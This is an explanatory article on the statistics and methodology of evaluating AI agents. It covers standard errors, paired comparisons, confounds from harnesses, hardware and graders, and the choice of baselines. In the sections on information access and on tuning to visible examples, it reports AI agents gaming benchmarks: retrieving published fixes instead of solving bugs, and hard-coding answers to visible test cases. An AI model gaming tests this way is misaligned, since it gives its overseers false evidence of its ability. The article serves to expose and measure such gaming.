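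The right standard error depends on whether the hotel wants to know how well the agent does on these three tasks or how well it would do on other requests like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. More runs can make the error in benchmark accuracy as small as the hotel likes, but not the error in generalized accuracy, because even exact success rates on three tasks leave the hotel uncertain about all the others. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

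### The variance of an average success rate

Suppose an evaluator draws M tasks independently from a large population and runs each one N times. The agent's true success rate p differs from task to task, with variance τ².

1. On a task with true rate p, one run has variance p(1 − p), so the observed rate over N independent runs has variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. Let w be the average of p(1 − p) over the population. The observed rate on a randomly drawn task varies because tasks differ (τ²) and because runs differ (w/N), so its total variance is τ² + w/N.
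3. The final score averages M such rates, which divides the variance by M:

variance of the average = τ²/M + w/(MN)

The standard error is the square root of this. For benchmark accuracy the tasks are fixed, so only the second term counts.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the formula with simulated data from 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose true success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 0.073 and a 95% interval of 34% to 63%. Treating all 400 runs as separate tasks wrongly gives a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large, and an interval of 43% to 53%. For benchmark accuracy, only run noise matters, and it gives a standard error of 0.020, so 0.025 is wrong for that purpose too.

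To estimate the standard error, the evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the M observed task rates by √M. The result includes both terms because the observed rates already contain run noise. The booking agent's rates of 100%, 60% and 0% have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the standard error is 50/√3 = 29 points. With an error that large, the test provides almost no information about how well the agent would handle the hotel's other requests.

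The formula also assumes that the tasks are a fair sample. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### More tasks or more runs

The table below applies the formula to a budget of 400 runs, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 (τ² = 1/12 and w = 1/6).

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error, tasks like these | Standard error, these tasks only |
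|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 8 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points | 2.0 points |

Running a new task always improves an estimate of generalized accuracy more than rerunning an old one. With only 20 tasks, even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 6.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the same point for a fixed set of questions with this spread of difficulty. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

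New tasks cost money to write and check, however. If a new task costs c_t and a run costs c_r, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

N = √(c_t × w / (c_r × τ²))

runs per task. At $50 per task and 50 cents per run, with w twice τ² as above, this gives 14 runs. If the tasks already exist, the evaluator should use as many of them as possible before repeating any. Extra runs are the better purchase when the question concerns these tasks only, when the evaluator needs pass^k, or, as explained below, when two similar systems are being compared on the same tasks.

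How much of the variation in results comes from differences between tasks, rather than between runs of the same task, depends on the kind of task. In NIST's analysis, models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about small tables of data and on questions about whether arguments are logically valid. The table questions differed more from one another than the logic questions did, but results on any single table question were more consistent. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic questions.

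### Run noise in published scores

Bjarnason and colleagues measured run noise by running each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 software faults. Across 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation between scores ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

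n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

complete passes through the benchmark for each agent, where σ is that standard deviation. At the median σ, a two-point difference takes 9 passes and a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 runs per agent. A report that a new method raised a score from 31% to 33%, based on one pass each, is therefore weak evidence of any improvement.

These numbers cover benchmark accuracy only. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in one harness, and its score varied between passes with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single yes-or-no result at that success rate has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226. With 500 tasks, variation between runs accounts for 500 × 0.015² = 0.113 of that variance, which leaves 0.113 for differences between tasks. The choice of tasks therefore adds a standard error of √(0.113/500) = 1.5 points, which more passes would not reduce.

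An agent's average score can stay steady while its results on single tasks vary widely. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each of six passes, yet it solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes one task on which three runs from the same starting state scored 0, 0.679 and something in between. That case was chosen for its contrast, but a hotel with a handful of tasks can't rely on such swings cancelling out.

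### Small samples and perfect scores

The interval of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred results. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Miller recommends the same interval for evaluations with many questions, so the two papers mainly disagree about how many questions are enough.

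Bowyer and colleagues prefer either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in N runs, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + c, 1 + N − c) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. A third method, the exact or Clopper-Pearson interval, never covers too little but is usually wider than necessary. For repeated runs of one task, the four methods give:

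| Successes | Bell curve | Wilson | Bayesian | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% | 22% to 88% | 15% to 95% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0.4% to 46% | 0% to 52% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 99.9% | 83% to 100% |

The bell-curve interval is impossible in the first row and absurdly certain in the other two.

The same false certainty affects pass^k. For one task, the unbiased estimate averages over all groups of k runs. Two groups that share r runs contain 2k − r different runs, so both groups succeed completely with probability p^(2k − r). From this, Milletarì and Kundu derive

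variance of estimated pass^k = sum over r from 1 to k of h(r) × (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

where h(r) is the chance that two randomly chosen groups share exactly r runs. For the booking agent's cheapest-room task, with three successes in five runs, two random pairs share one run with probability 0.6 and both runs with probability 0.1. Using 0.6 for p, the variance is 0.6 × (0.6³ − 0.6⁴) + 0.1 × (0.6² − 0.6⁴) = 0.075. The estimated pass^2 of 30% therefore has a standard error of 27 points.

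After 20 successes in 20 runs, the formula gives an estimated error of zero, because the observed rate is p = 1. An exact bound avoids this. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 straight successes is p^20, which falls to 5% when p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 86%. So the evaluator can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is at least 86%. (The exact interval in the table starts at 83% because it allows for error on both sides.) At a true rate of 86%, the chance of another 20 straight successes is 5%, so the observed result is compatible with a pass^20 anywhere from 5% to 100%.

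To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on a task, the hotel needs 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99^299 is just under 5%. If one run fails, it needs 473 runs in total. To show a 99.9% success rate, it needs 2,995 runs without a failure.

Results on many tasks together can support a stronger claim than the result on one task. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench in all 20 runs. If its true success rate had been 86% on every task, it would have passed only about 25 tasks in all 20 runs, so its true rate on most of the 241 must be higher than 86%.

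### A Bayesian score for a whole benchmark

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bayesian method to all the tasks in a benchmark. If every success rate is assumed equally likely at the start, a task with c successes in N runs has an estimated success rate of (c + 1)/(N + 2), and the score is the average of these estimates. The booking agent's three tasks get 6/7, 4/7 and 1/7, an average of 52%. The score's standard deviation is 8 points, and the tasks with five and zero successes rightly contribute to it.

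If every task has the same number of runs, this method ranks systems in the same order as their plain success rates. It adds an uncertainty estimate that doesn't shrink to zero when the success rate is 0% or 100%. That estimate covers only benchmark accuracy, so the 8 points should be compared with the hotel's run noise, not with the 29 points above.

Hariri and colleagues also tested how many runs model rankings need to settle, using 11 models and up to 80 runs per question on mathematics contests. On two contests, their method's ranking settled after an average of 44 and 27 runs, compared with about 70 and 49 for pass@k. The test favours their method because it compared both rankings with the ranking by average success after 80 runs, and pass@k measures something other than average success.

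The advice not to declare a winner when two confidence intervals overlap is cautious. If two scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.9 standard errors, while a direct test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.8 standard errors for significance.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Suppose the hotel tries a second agent on its three tasks and gets 100%, 80% and 20%, compared with 100%, 60% and 0% for the first. The averages are 67% and 53%, with standard errors of 24 and 29 points. If the hotel treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference of 13 points has a standard error of √(24² + 29²) = 38 points.

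But both agents did well on the same task and badly on the same task. A paired comparison uses the difference on each task, here 0, 20 and 20 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so the standard error of their average is 11.5/√3 = 6.7 points. Three tasks are still too few for a conclusion, because the average difference would have to exceed 4.3 standard errors, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples.

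Pairing removes the difficulty that the two systems share, but not run noise, since each system's runs vary independently. That is why extra runs help more here than they do for a single score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded the task noise left after pairing. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference that counts as significant was:

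| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run per problem | 11 points |
| Paired, one run per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many runs per problem | 2 to 4 points |

Miller gives a formula for planning such a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, the evaluator needs

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + 2w/N) / Δ²

tasks, if both systems have the same run noise w. Here ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between their true success rates. Suppose difficulty is evenly spread for both systems, as in the earlier example, and their true rates have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12, and detecting a three-point difference takes 3,634 tasks with one run each, 1,309 with five, 873 with 20 and 727 with unlimited runs. Miller gives 969 for the last case because he sets ω² to 1/9, but his own formula yields 1/12.

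Readers who can see only the published averages can use a rule of thumb from Wang. With one run per task, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/M), where p is the success rate and M is the number of tasks. On 500 tasks with a success rate near 50%, this is 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.4 points could be chance.

When each task has a single pass-or-fail result, a comparison of two systems depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose one system passes 241 of 507 tasks and another passes 231. If their results differ on D tasks, the difference of ten passes has a standard error of about √D. It would be significant only if D were 26 or less, and D can't be calculated from the totals.

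Pairing two systems' results by task makes no difference when comparing their benchmark accuracy, because the tasks are fixed and the run noise of the two systems is unrelated. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore lose no precision by using a formula that compares plain averages.

### The fine-tuned Qwen model

On the tasks in ThinkingBox-Bench, Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after Microsoft's extra training.

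| Company | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | 104 | 53.4% | 62.7% | 9.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Car insurer | 100 | 47.9% | 56.5% | 8.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Consultancy | 101 | 45.7% | 54.5% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| Retailer | 98 | 64.0% | 67.9% | 3.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Bank | 104 | 47.9% | 62.4% | 14.5 points | 1.2 points |

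The standard errors in the last column are about what run noise alone would produce with 20 runs per task, so they apply to these 507 tasks. The error is larger for other tasks like them. The standard errors Milletarì and Kundu give for each model imply an error of about 2.3 points for the overall difference, before any reduction from pairing. The overall gain of 9 points is four times that, so it is clear both for these tasks and for others like them.

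The 95% interval for the difference includes zero at both pass@5 and pass@20. One reason is that pass@5 barely rises when a model improves on tasks it could already do. If training raises the success rate on a task from 50% to 70%, pass@1 rises by 20 points, but pass@5 rises only from 97% to almost 100%. The result doesn't prove that the training added no new abilities, since the interval also includes small gains and losses.

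Milletarì and Kundu also tested each task separately and found significant changes on 164 of the 507. If the training had changed nothing, about 25 tasks would have shown significant changes by chance. The number of false positives may be higher, because the paper uses intervals that assume a normal distribution, and these are too narrow for tasks with success rates near 0% or 100%. Each of the 164 tasks needs more runs before anyone draws conclusions about it.

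### Tasks that share a source

Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as variants of one template or faults in one program. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much precision this costs. If each source supplies m tasks and results within a source have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

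In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems built from templates, the correlation between results on problems from the same template (ρ) was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. For the software faults in SWE-bench Verified, ρ within each repository was only about 0.03, but the standard deviation for 40 tasks still rose from 7.1 points with randomly chosen tasks to 9.0 points with tasks from two repositories. If the hotel wrote 40 refund requests that differed only in names and dates, and their results were as closely correlated as those for the mathematics problems, the 40 requests would provide little more information than a single task.

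A cluster bootstrap accounts for tasks that share a source. A program randomly draws sources from the test, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It includes all the tasks and runs from each source it draws, then recalculates the score. After thousands of repeats, the middle 95% of the scores forms the confidence interval. If the tasks are unrelated, each task counts as its own source. The method suits scores with no simple error formula, such as a benchmark's average pass^k. For a paired comparison, the program keeps both systems' results on each task together.

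Bootstrapping over sources fails when there are few of them. In Qiu's tests, intervals meant to cover the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories and never with one. ThinkingBox-Bench has only five companies, so a bootstrap over companies would be a poor guide to results for a sixth. To correct for this, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage for pass@1 back to between 93% and 98%, but coverage for pass@16 fell as low as 76%.

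### Grounding errors and retries

Actions within a run are related too, because an agent that makes a mistake often repeats it. In an earlier example, agent A made 20 bad calls out of 100 (20%), all of them repeated searches in two of its ten runs. Agent B made five out of 80 (6.3%), in five different runs. If calls were independent, the standard errors would be 4.0 and 2.7 percentage points, and the difference between the agents would look significant.

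Miller's clustered standard error corrects for this. For each run, the evaluator subtracts the expected number of bad calls (the overall rate times the number of calls in the run) from the actual number, then squares the result. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the total number of calls. Agent A's two bad runs each had 10 bad calls out of 18, which is 10 − 0.2 × 18 = 6.4 more than expected. Its other eight runs each had no bad calls out of 8, which gives 0 − 0.2 × 8 = −1.6. The standard error is √(2 × 6.4² + 8 × 1.6²)/100 = 0.10, or 10 points, and for agent B it is 2 points. The 14-point difference between the agents is now well within chance. If the runs come from several tasks, the evaluator should group the calls by task instead, since runs of the same task are also related.

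The same caution applies when a log contains no bad calls. If the booking agent had made no bad calls in 120, the 95% upper bound on its bad-call rate would be 2.5%, but only if the calls were independent. Counting the 15 runs instead, the hotel could claim only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 18% of runs contain a bad call.

The variance formula also works for retry counts, since Milletarì and Kundu's derivation holds for any score with a finite variance. With the same retry limit throughout, the evaluator averages the attempts per run on each task, then divides the standard deviation of those averages by √M to get the standard error. Attempts per success is a ratio, so a bootstrap is simpler. The program resamples tasks, or runs if there is only one task, and divides total attempts by total successes in each sample. In the earlier example, ten runs of one booking task took 22 attempts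 and produced seven successes, or 3.1 attempts per success. The standard error is about 0.9, so ten runs are too few to distinguish an agent that needs two attempts per success from one that needs four.

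## Comparing models, systems and baselines

A standard error shows whether a gap between two scores could be due to chance, but not whether the higher score came from a better agent or an easier test. If the hotel gives a new booking agent three attempts per task and the old agent one, extra runs will only measure the effect of that mismatch more precisely.

### A matched test

A fair comparison changes one thing and keeps everything else the same.

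1. Decide what to compare: two models, two harnesses around the same model, or two complete products.
2. Give both systems the same tasks, from the same version of the benchmark.
3. Use the same harness, tools and access to outside information, except for the part under comparison.
4. Set the same retry limit, time limit, spending limit and hardware.
5. Grade every run with the same version of the same grader, and treat infrastructure failures by one rule.
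6. Alternate the two systems' runs over the same days, since servers may be slower at busy times.
7. Publish the result of every run by task, with its attempts, its cost and the cause of any crash.

With per-task results, readers can limit the comparison to tasks that both systems tried, pair the results, or give more weight to the tasks they care about.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?*, used a matched design to test whether phone-operating agents need screenshots. GPT-4o and o4-mini each attempted 75 everyday tasks in Android apps twice, once with a text description of the screen and once with the text plus a screenshot, for a total of 300 runs. Because the tasks were the same, any difference in a model's results between the two inputs comes from the screenshot or from chance. Screenshots raised success only marginally, and with one run per combination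 of task, model and input, such a small gain could easily be chance.

If the hotel compares two finished products, it can't run their models in the same harness. It may still learn which product to buy, but not which model is better.

### Tasks, harness, tools and grader

Two scores on the same benchmark can cover different tasks. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI tested its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. A model that solves 334 of the 477 scores 70%. On all 500, it could score from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

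Benchmarks also change over time. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks in version 2.1, and agents then solved several that none had solved before. Its version numbers now show what evaluators must do after a change. If the first number changes, they must rerun their agents. If the second changes, they only need to regrade old runs, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid.

A different harness can reverse the order of two models. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* team ran the same models in two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser-Use, on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives these accuracies and total costs:

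| Model | SeeAct | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42%, $171 | 32%, $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37%, $246 | 40%, $1,577 |

GPT-5 leads by five points in SeeAct, and Claude Sonnet 4 leads by eight in Browser-Use. Most of the leaderboard's results come from single runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

The paper highlights that Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost nine times as much as GPT-5 in SeeAct for nearly the same accuracy. That comparison changes both the model and the harness, but the table also shows the effect of changing each one alone. Moving from SeeAct to Browser-Use multiplied the cost by 4.3 or 6.4, depending on the model, while moving from GPT-5 to Claude multiplied it by 1.4 or 2.1, depending on the harness. The harness therefore accounts for most of the difference in cost.

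A harness built for one benchmark usually does better on it than a general-purpose harness. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, the specialised harness won 9 of 12 comparisons in which both harnesses ran the same model. On 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, it won 11 of 12. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. However, the published costs probably overstate its advantage on SWE-bench, because they leave out the discount the specialised harness gets for text it sends repeatedly.

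Access to information matters as much as tools. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software bugs whose fixes are public. The model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes instead of working one out. Cursor then hid each program's history and restricted internet access.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
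| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus leads Composer by at least 12 points under either condition. If an evaluator gave Composer open access and Opus restricted access, Composer would seem slightly better. Composer is Cursor's own model, and its score fell more than Opus's did under restricted access, so the company had little to gain from publishing the result.

Changing the grader can raise or lower scores. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), stricter tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Those solutions came from 30 agents on 500 tasks, so the average score would fall by about 15 percentage points (2,184 out of 15,000). In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) relaxed tests that demanded details the task never mentioned, and 61% of 2,186 failed solutions then passed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30%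 of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An evaluator who improves a grader should therefore regrade the baseline's runs too.

### Hardware, time and money

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic varied only the computing resources. It ran one Claude model in one harness on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting stopped any run that exceeded the memory recommended for its task, and the most generous had no limit. Between the strictest and the most generous settings, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points and the share of runs that ended in infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

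Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. When Anthropic raised the memory limit to three times the recommended amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance could explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4 points, because the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical task, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-analysis software, and under a strict limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit, so the choice of limit affects which model looks better.

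The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.5 points. Anthropic advises readers to distrust leads of less than three points unless the evaluators used matching, documented set-ups. That margin is in addition to run-to-run noise, which can move a score by several points even when the set-up is unchanged.

Time limits and spending limits favour different agents. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a test of whether agents can find faults in interactive software, allowed eight hours per task. Grok 4.6 passed 59.0% of the tasks, averaging 12 minutes and $6.41 per task. Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 57.5%, averaging 102 minutes and $0.76. A one-hour limit would probably have stopped most of Qwen's runs and few of Grok's, while a two-dollar limit would have done the reverse. The two agents also used different harnesses, so the differences in time and cost are not due to the models alone.

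Published scores seldom isolate the effect of a time limit. The third-party page *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists GPT-5.4 at 68.3% with the standard limits and 75.3% with four-hour limits, but the second figure also comes from a corrected set of tasks. Terminal-Bench has since set the limit for every task at eight hours, which the leading models rarely reach. This reduces the influence of server speed but hides how long an agent takes. An evaluator who removes a limit should therefore report time and cost alongside the success rate.

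The model behind a name can also change. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the hosting company Together AI replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so results from before and after the switch are for different models. Reasoning-effort labels such as "high" are not equivalent across providers, and higher effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of the 36 comparisons the leaderboard team made.

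### Auditing a claim of 90%

Suppose a vendor reports that its new booking system completes 90% of tasks and the old one 70%. According to the report's notes, the new system had up to three attempts at each task and the old one had only one.

Such a mismatch can be very large. In the ThinkingBox tests, Qwen3.8-27B completed 51.7% of tasks per run but 89.4% at least once in 20 runs. If the 89.4% figure were compared with Claude Opus 5's single-run rate of 66.5%, the weaker model would seem to lead by 23 percentage points.

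To put the vendor's systems on equal terms, assume first that all tasks are equally hard and that attempts are independent. If the new system succeeds with probability p per attempt, then

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.90, so 1 − p = 0.464 and p = 0.536

Three attempts would take the baseline to 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973.

| | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| New system | 54% (calculated) | 90% (reported) |
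| Baseline | 70% (reported) | 97% (calculated) |

The vendor compared the top-right cell of the table with the bottom-left cell. Within each column, the baseline performs better, by 16 points in one and 7 points in the other.

However, the 97% is an upper limit. If the baseline always completes 70% of the tasks and never completes the others, extra attempts leave its success rate at 70%. If it always completes 60% of the tasks and has a 25% chance on each of the rest, its single-attempt rate is again 70%, but three attempts raise it to 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.75³) = 83%. Depending on how difficulty varies across tasks, the baseline could reach anything from 70% to 97% with three attempts, and the vendor's 90% is within that range.

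The new system's calculated single-attempt rate also depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. It is 54% if all tasks are equally hard, and up to 90% if the first attempt succeeds on every task the system can do. Either system could therefore be better, given the two reported numbers. The new system's rate could also be below 54% if the system learns from its failed attempts.

The auditor also has to ask what triggered the retries. If the test software used the answer key to decide when to try again, the 90% is a pass@3, which the hotel can't reproduce in daily use. If the new system used its own verifier, the baseline should get the same one. Even the hotel's judging model from the earlier example, which rejects 5% of correct runs and accepts 20% of wrong ones, could serve as a verifier for the baseline. If all tasks are equally difficult, each baseline attempt has a 0.7 × 0.95 =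 0.665 probability of producing an accepted correct result and a 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.275 probability of being rejected. Over three attempts, the share of accepted correct results is 0.665 × (1 + 0.275 + 0.275²) ≈ 90%, so the old system with this mediocre verifier would match the vendor's figure.

Logs can settle most of this. The vendor already has the new system's first attempts, so its single-attempt rate needs no new runs. The auditor only has to run the baseline with up to three attempts and the same verifier. The results might look like this:

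| Tasks completed by | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system | 62% | 82% | 90% |
| Baseline | 70% | 80% | 84% |

With enough tasks to rule out chance, these results would show that the old system is better with one try and the new one is better with several. The hotel might then use the new system to search for rooms, where a repeat is harmless, and keep the old one for refunds.

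### Counting infrastructure failures

Some runs fail because of a problem with the network, a quota or a test machine. Evaluators can exclude these runs from the success rate to estimate how well the agent works when the service is up, or count them as failures to estimate what users would experience.

The choice of what to compare can greatly change a result. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested language models as planners for a simulated robot arm. In the pilot, all 99 attempts with OpenAI's service failed before the simulation began. Network or other runtime errors stopped 70 of them, an exhausted quota stopped 26, and three ended before the first step. Another 70 attempts used a model running on a local computer, and none crashed.

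| | Attempts | Infrastructure failures | Successes | Rate if they count as failures | Rate without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's service | 99 | 99 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Local model | 70 | 0 | 20 | 29% | 29% |
| All | 169 | 99 | 20 | 12% | 29% |

None of OpenAI's models got as far as moving the arm, so the 0% result doesn't measure how well they plan. At least 26 of the failures came from the limits of one customer's account, so the result isn't a fair measure of the service either. Joy kept the pilot separate from the main experiment and published the full count, so readers can see what the final results omit.

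Leaving crashed runs out of the success rate is safe only if crashes happen at random. If an agent crashes on its hardest tasks, leaving those runs out inflates its success rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed and 6 crash. The success rate is 60% if the crashes count as failures and 64% if they are left out, and it would have been 66% if all six crashed runs had otherwise succeeded. In Anthropic's strictest setting, most of the crashed runs were going to fail anyway. In a case like that, 60% would be the most accurate of the three figures.

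A better method is to repair the fault and repeat the run from a clean start. The evaluator should decide beforehand which errors qualify, apply the same rule to both systems, and report how many of each system's runs were repeated. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or outputs that exceed its length limit, which are the agent's own failures. Runs that exceed their memory limit are harder to classify, because the cause may be a brief spike that a normal machine would tolerate or an agent that installs far more software than it needs.

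Some infrastructure failures leave no visible error. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* warns that when a provider refuses a request because of a rate limit and the harness does not report the refusal, the grader records a wrong answer. This makes models with lower rate limits look less capable than they are.

### Choosing a baseline

The leaderboard team includes an agent with zero accuracy and zero cost in its charts because a company can always decide not to use an agent. But zero accuracy is the wrong baseline for some benchmarks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, one of the nine benchmarks on the leaderboard, so the baseline there should be 38%.

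Ordinary software can do some tasks without a language model. In Alpha's main experiment, a fixed script and the language model Llama-3 each planned 75 attempts to move a block, with the same starting positions and faults. The script succeeded in 64% of attempts and the model in 44%. Joy traces the whole gap to one kind of fault, which damaged the text of the plan and could not affect the script because it never writes its plan as text. In the 15 pairs of attempts with this fault, the script always succeeded and the model always failed. In the other 60 pairs, each succeeded 33 times, or 55%.

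The 20-point gap therefore measures the weakness of sending plans as text, and its size depends partly on how often the experimenter chose to damage that text. Joy concludes from the tie that the model has no deficit in reasoning under physical faults. The tie is weak evidence for that, because these 60 cases could hardly reveal a difference between two competent planners. Both planners succeeded in all 25 runs with no fault or with slightly outdated positions, and both failed in all 15 where the arm received unreachable targets. In the remaining 20, the result depended on a random gripper slip that was identical for both. The script is still faster on this task, taking 0.15 seconds per run compared with the model's 15.8. The hotel should likewise compare its agent with an ordinary web form for date changes.

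**The same model with plain retries.** A complicated system may succeed more often simply because it makes more calls to its model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested this on HumanEval, whose short programming problems come with example tests. They compared three published agents with simple alternatives:

- *Retry* called the model up to five times at temperature zero, until its program passed the example tests.
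- *Warming* did the same but raised the temperature step by step from 0 to 0.5.
- *Escalation* began with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones after each failure.

The best of the elaborate agents was not significantly more accurate than warming over five runs of each. The agents Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. The developers had credited their agents' gains to planning, reflection or debugging, but none had tested these retry baselines on HumanEval. The models are now old and the problems are easy, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that such methods might help on harder tasks. A retry baseline is still necessary to separate the benefit of a new method from the benefit of extra attempts.

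**The previous system.** For a company that already runs an agent, the useful question is whether a new one improves on it. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, gave coding agents five working agents to improve, each with a target score of 100. They report the share of the remaining gap that each new version closed:

S = 100 × (new score − old score) / (100 − old score)

Of 25 attempts, 13 beat the original agent, nine did worse and three matched it. Only five differed from it by more than chance would explain, of which three were better and two were worse. Readers also need the raw scores, because S exaggerates losses from a high starting score. A 10-point fall gives S = −50 from a starting score of 80, but −12.5 from a starting score of 20.

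If the agent would replace work by **staff**, the hotel should give several staff members the same requests, tools and policy, and have the same grader mark their results. It should test several because people differ from one another, and it should not assume they would score 100%, because people also make mistakes. It should also record how long they take, since an agent that succeeds less often may still be worth using for the requests staff can't reach that day.

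### Tuning to visible examples

A developer who can see the test cases can build a system that handles those cases and little else. AgentSWE measures this by keeping some cases hidden. In ten of its tasks, a coding agent builds a complete new agent, such as one that translates scientific documents, from a written description. The coding agent sees two example cases and gets feedback on them as it works. Wang and colleagues then freeze the result and test it on six hidden cases. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones, and one of them contained ready-made answers to its two examples.

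Part of that drop arises because the hidden cases deliberately cover requirements that the examples leave out. The five improvement tasks give a cleaner comparison, since their visible and hidden cases come from the same pool. On these tasks, the chosen versions gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. On PinchBench, one of the five, two of the coding agents sorted tasks by keyword and handled each with instructions written for the visible categories. Their versions gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost about 15 each on the hidden ones.

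Choosing the version with the best visible score inflates that score even without such shortcuts. Wang and colleagues' procedure did this, and some of the versions it kept scored highest by chance. If a developer tries ten equally good versions on a test with a standard error of two points and reports the best one, its score will be about three points too high on average. An untuned baseline's score isn't inflated in this way. For a fair comparison, both systems need a similar amount of tuning on the visible cases and a single final test on hidden ones.

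Visible examples help a builder understand what the user wants. In a smaller experiment with three builds per condition, providing two examples instead of none raised hidden-case scores by about 30 points on two document tasks. Providing four instead of two did not raise scores further.

Leaks can also come from the benchmark itself. The leaderboard team used an agent supplied with τ-bench and found, after spending about $1,000 on runs, that the agent's instructions contained examples taken from the test. They discarded all of the agent's results. The accuracy figures alone had not revealed the problem, which emerged only when a model searched the logs.

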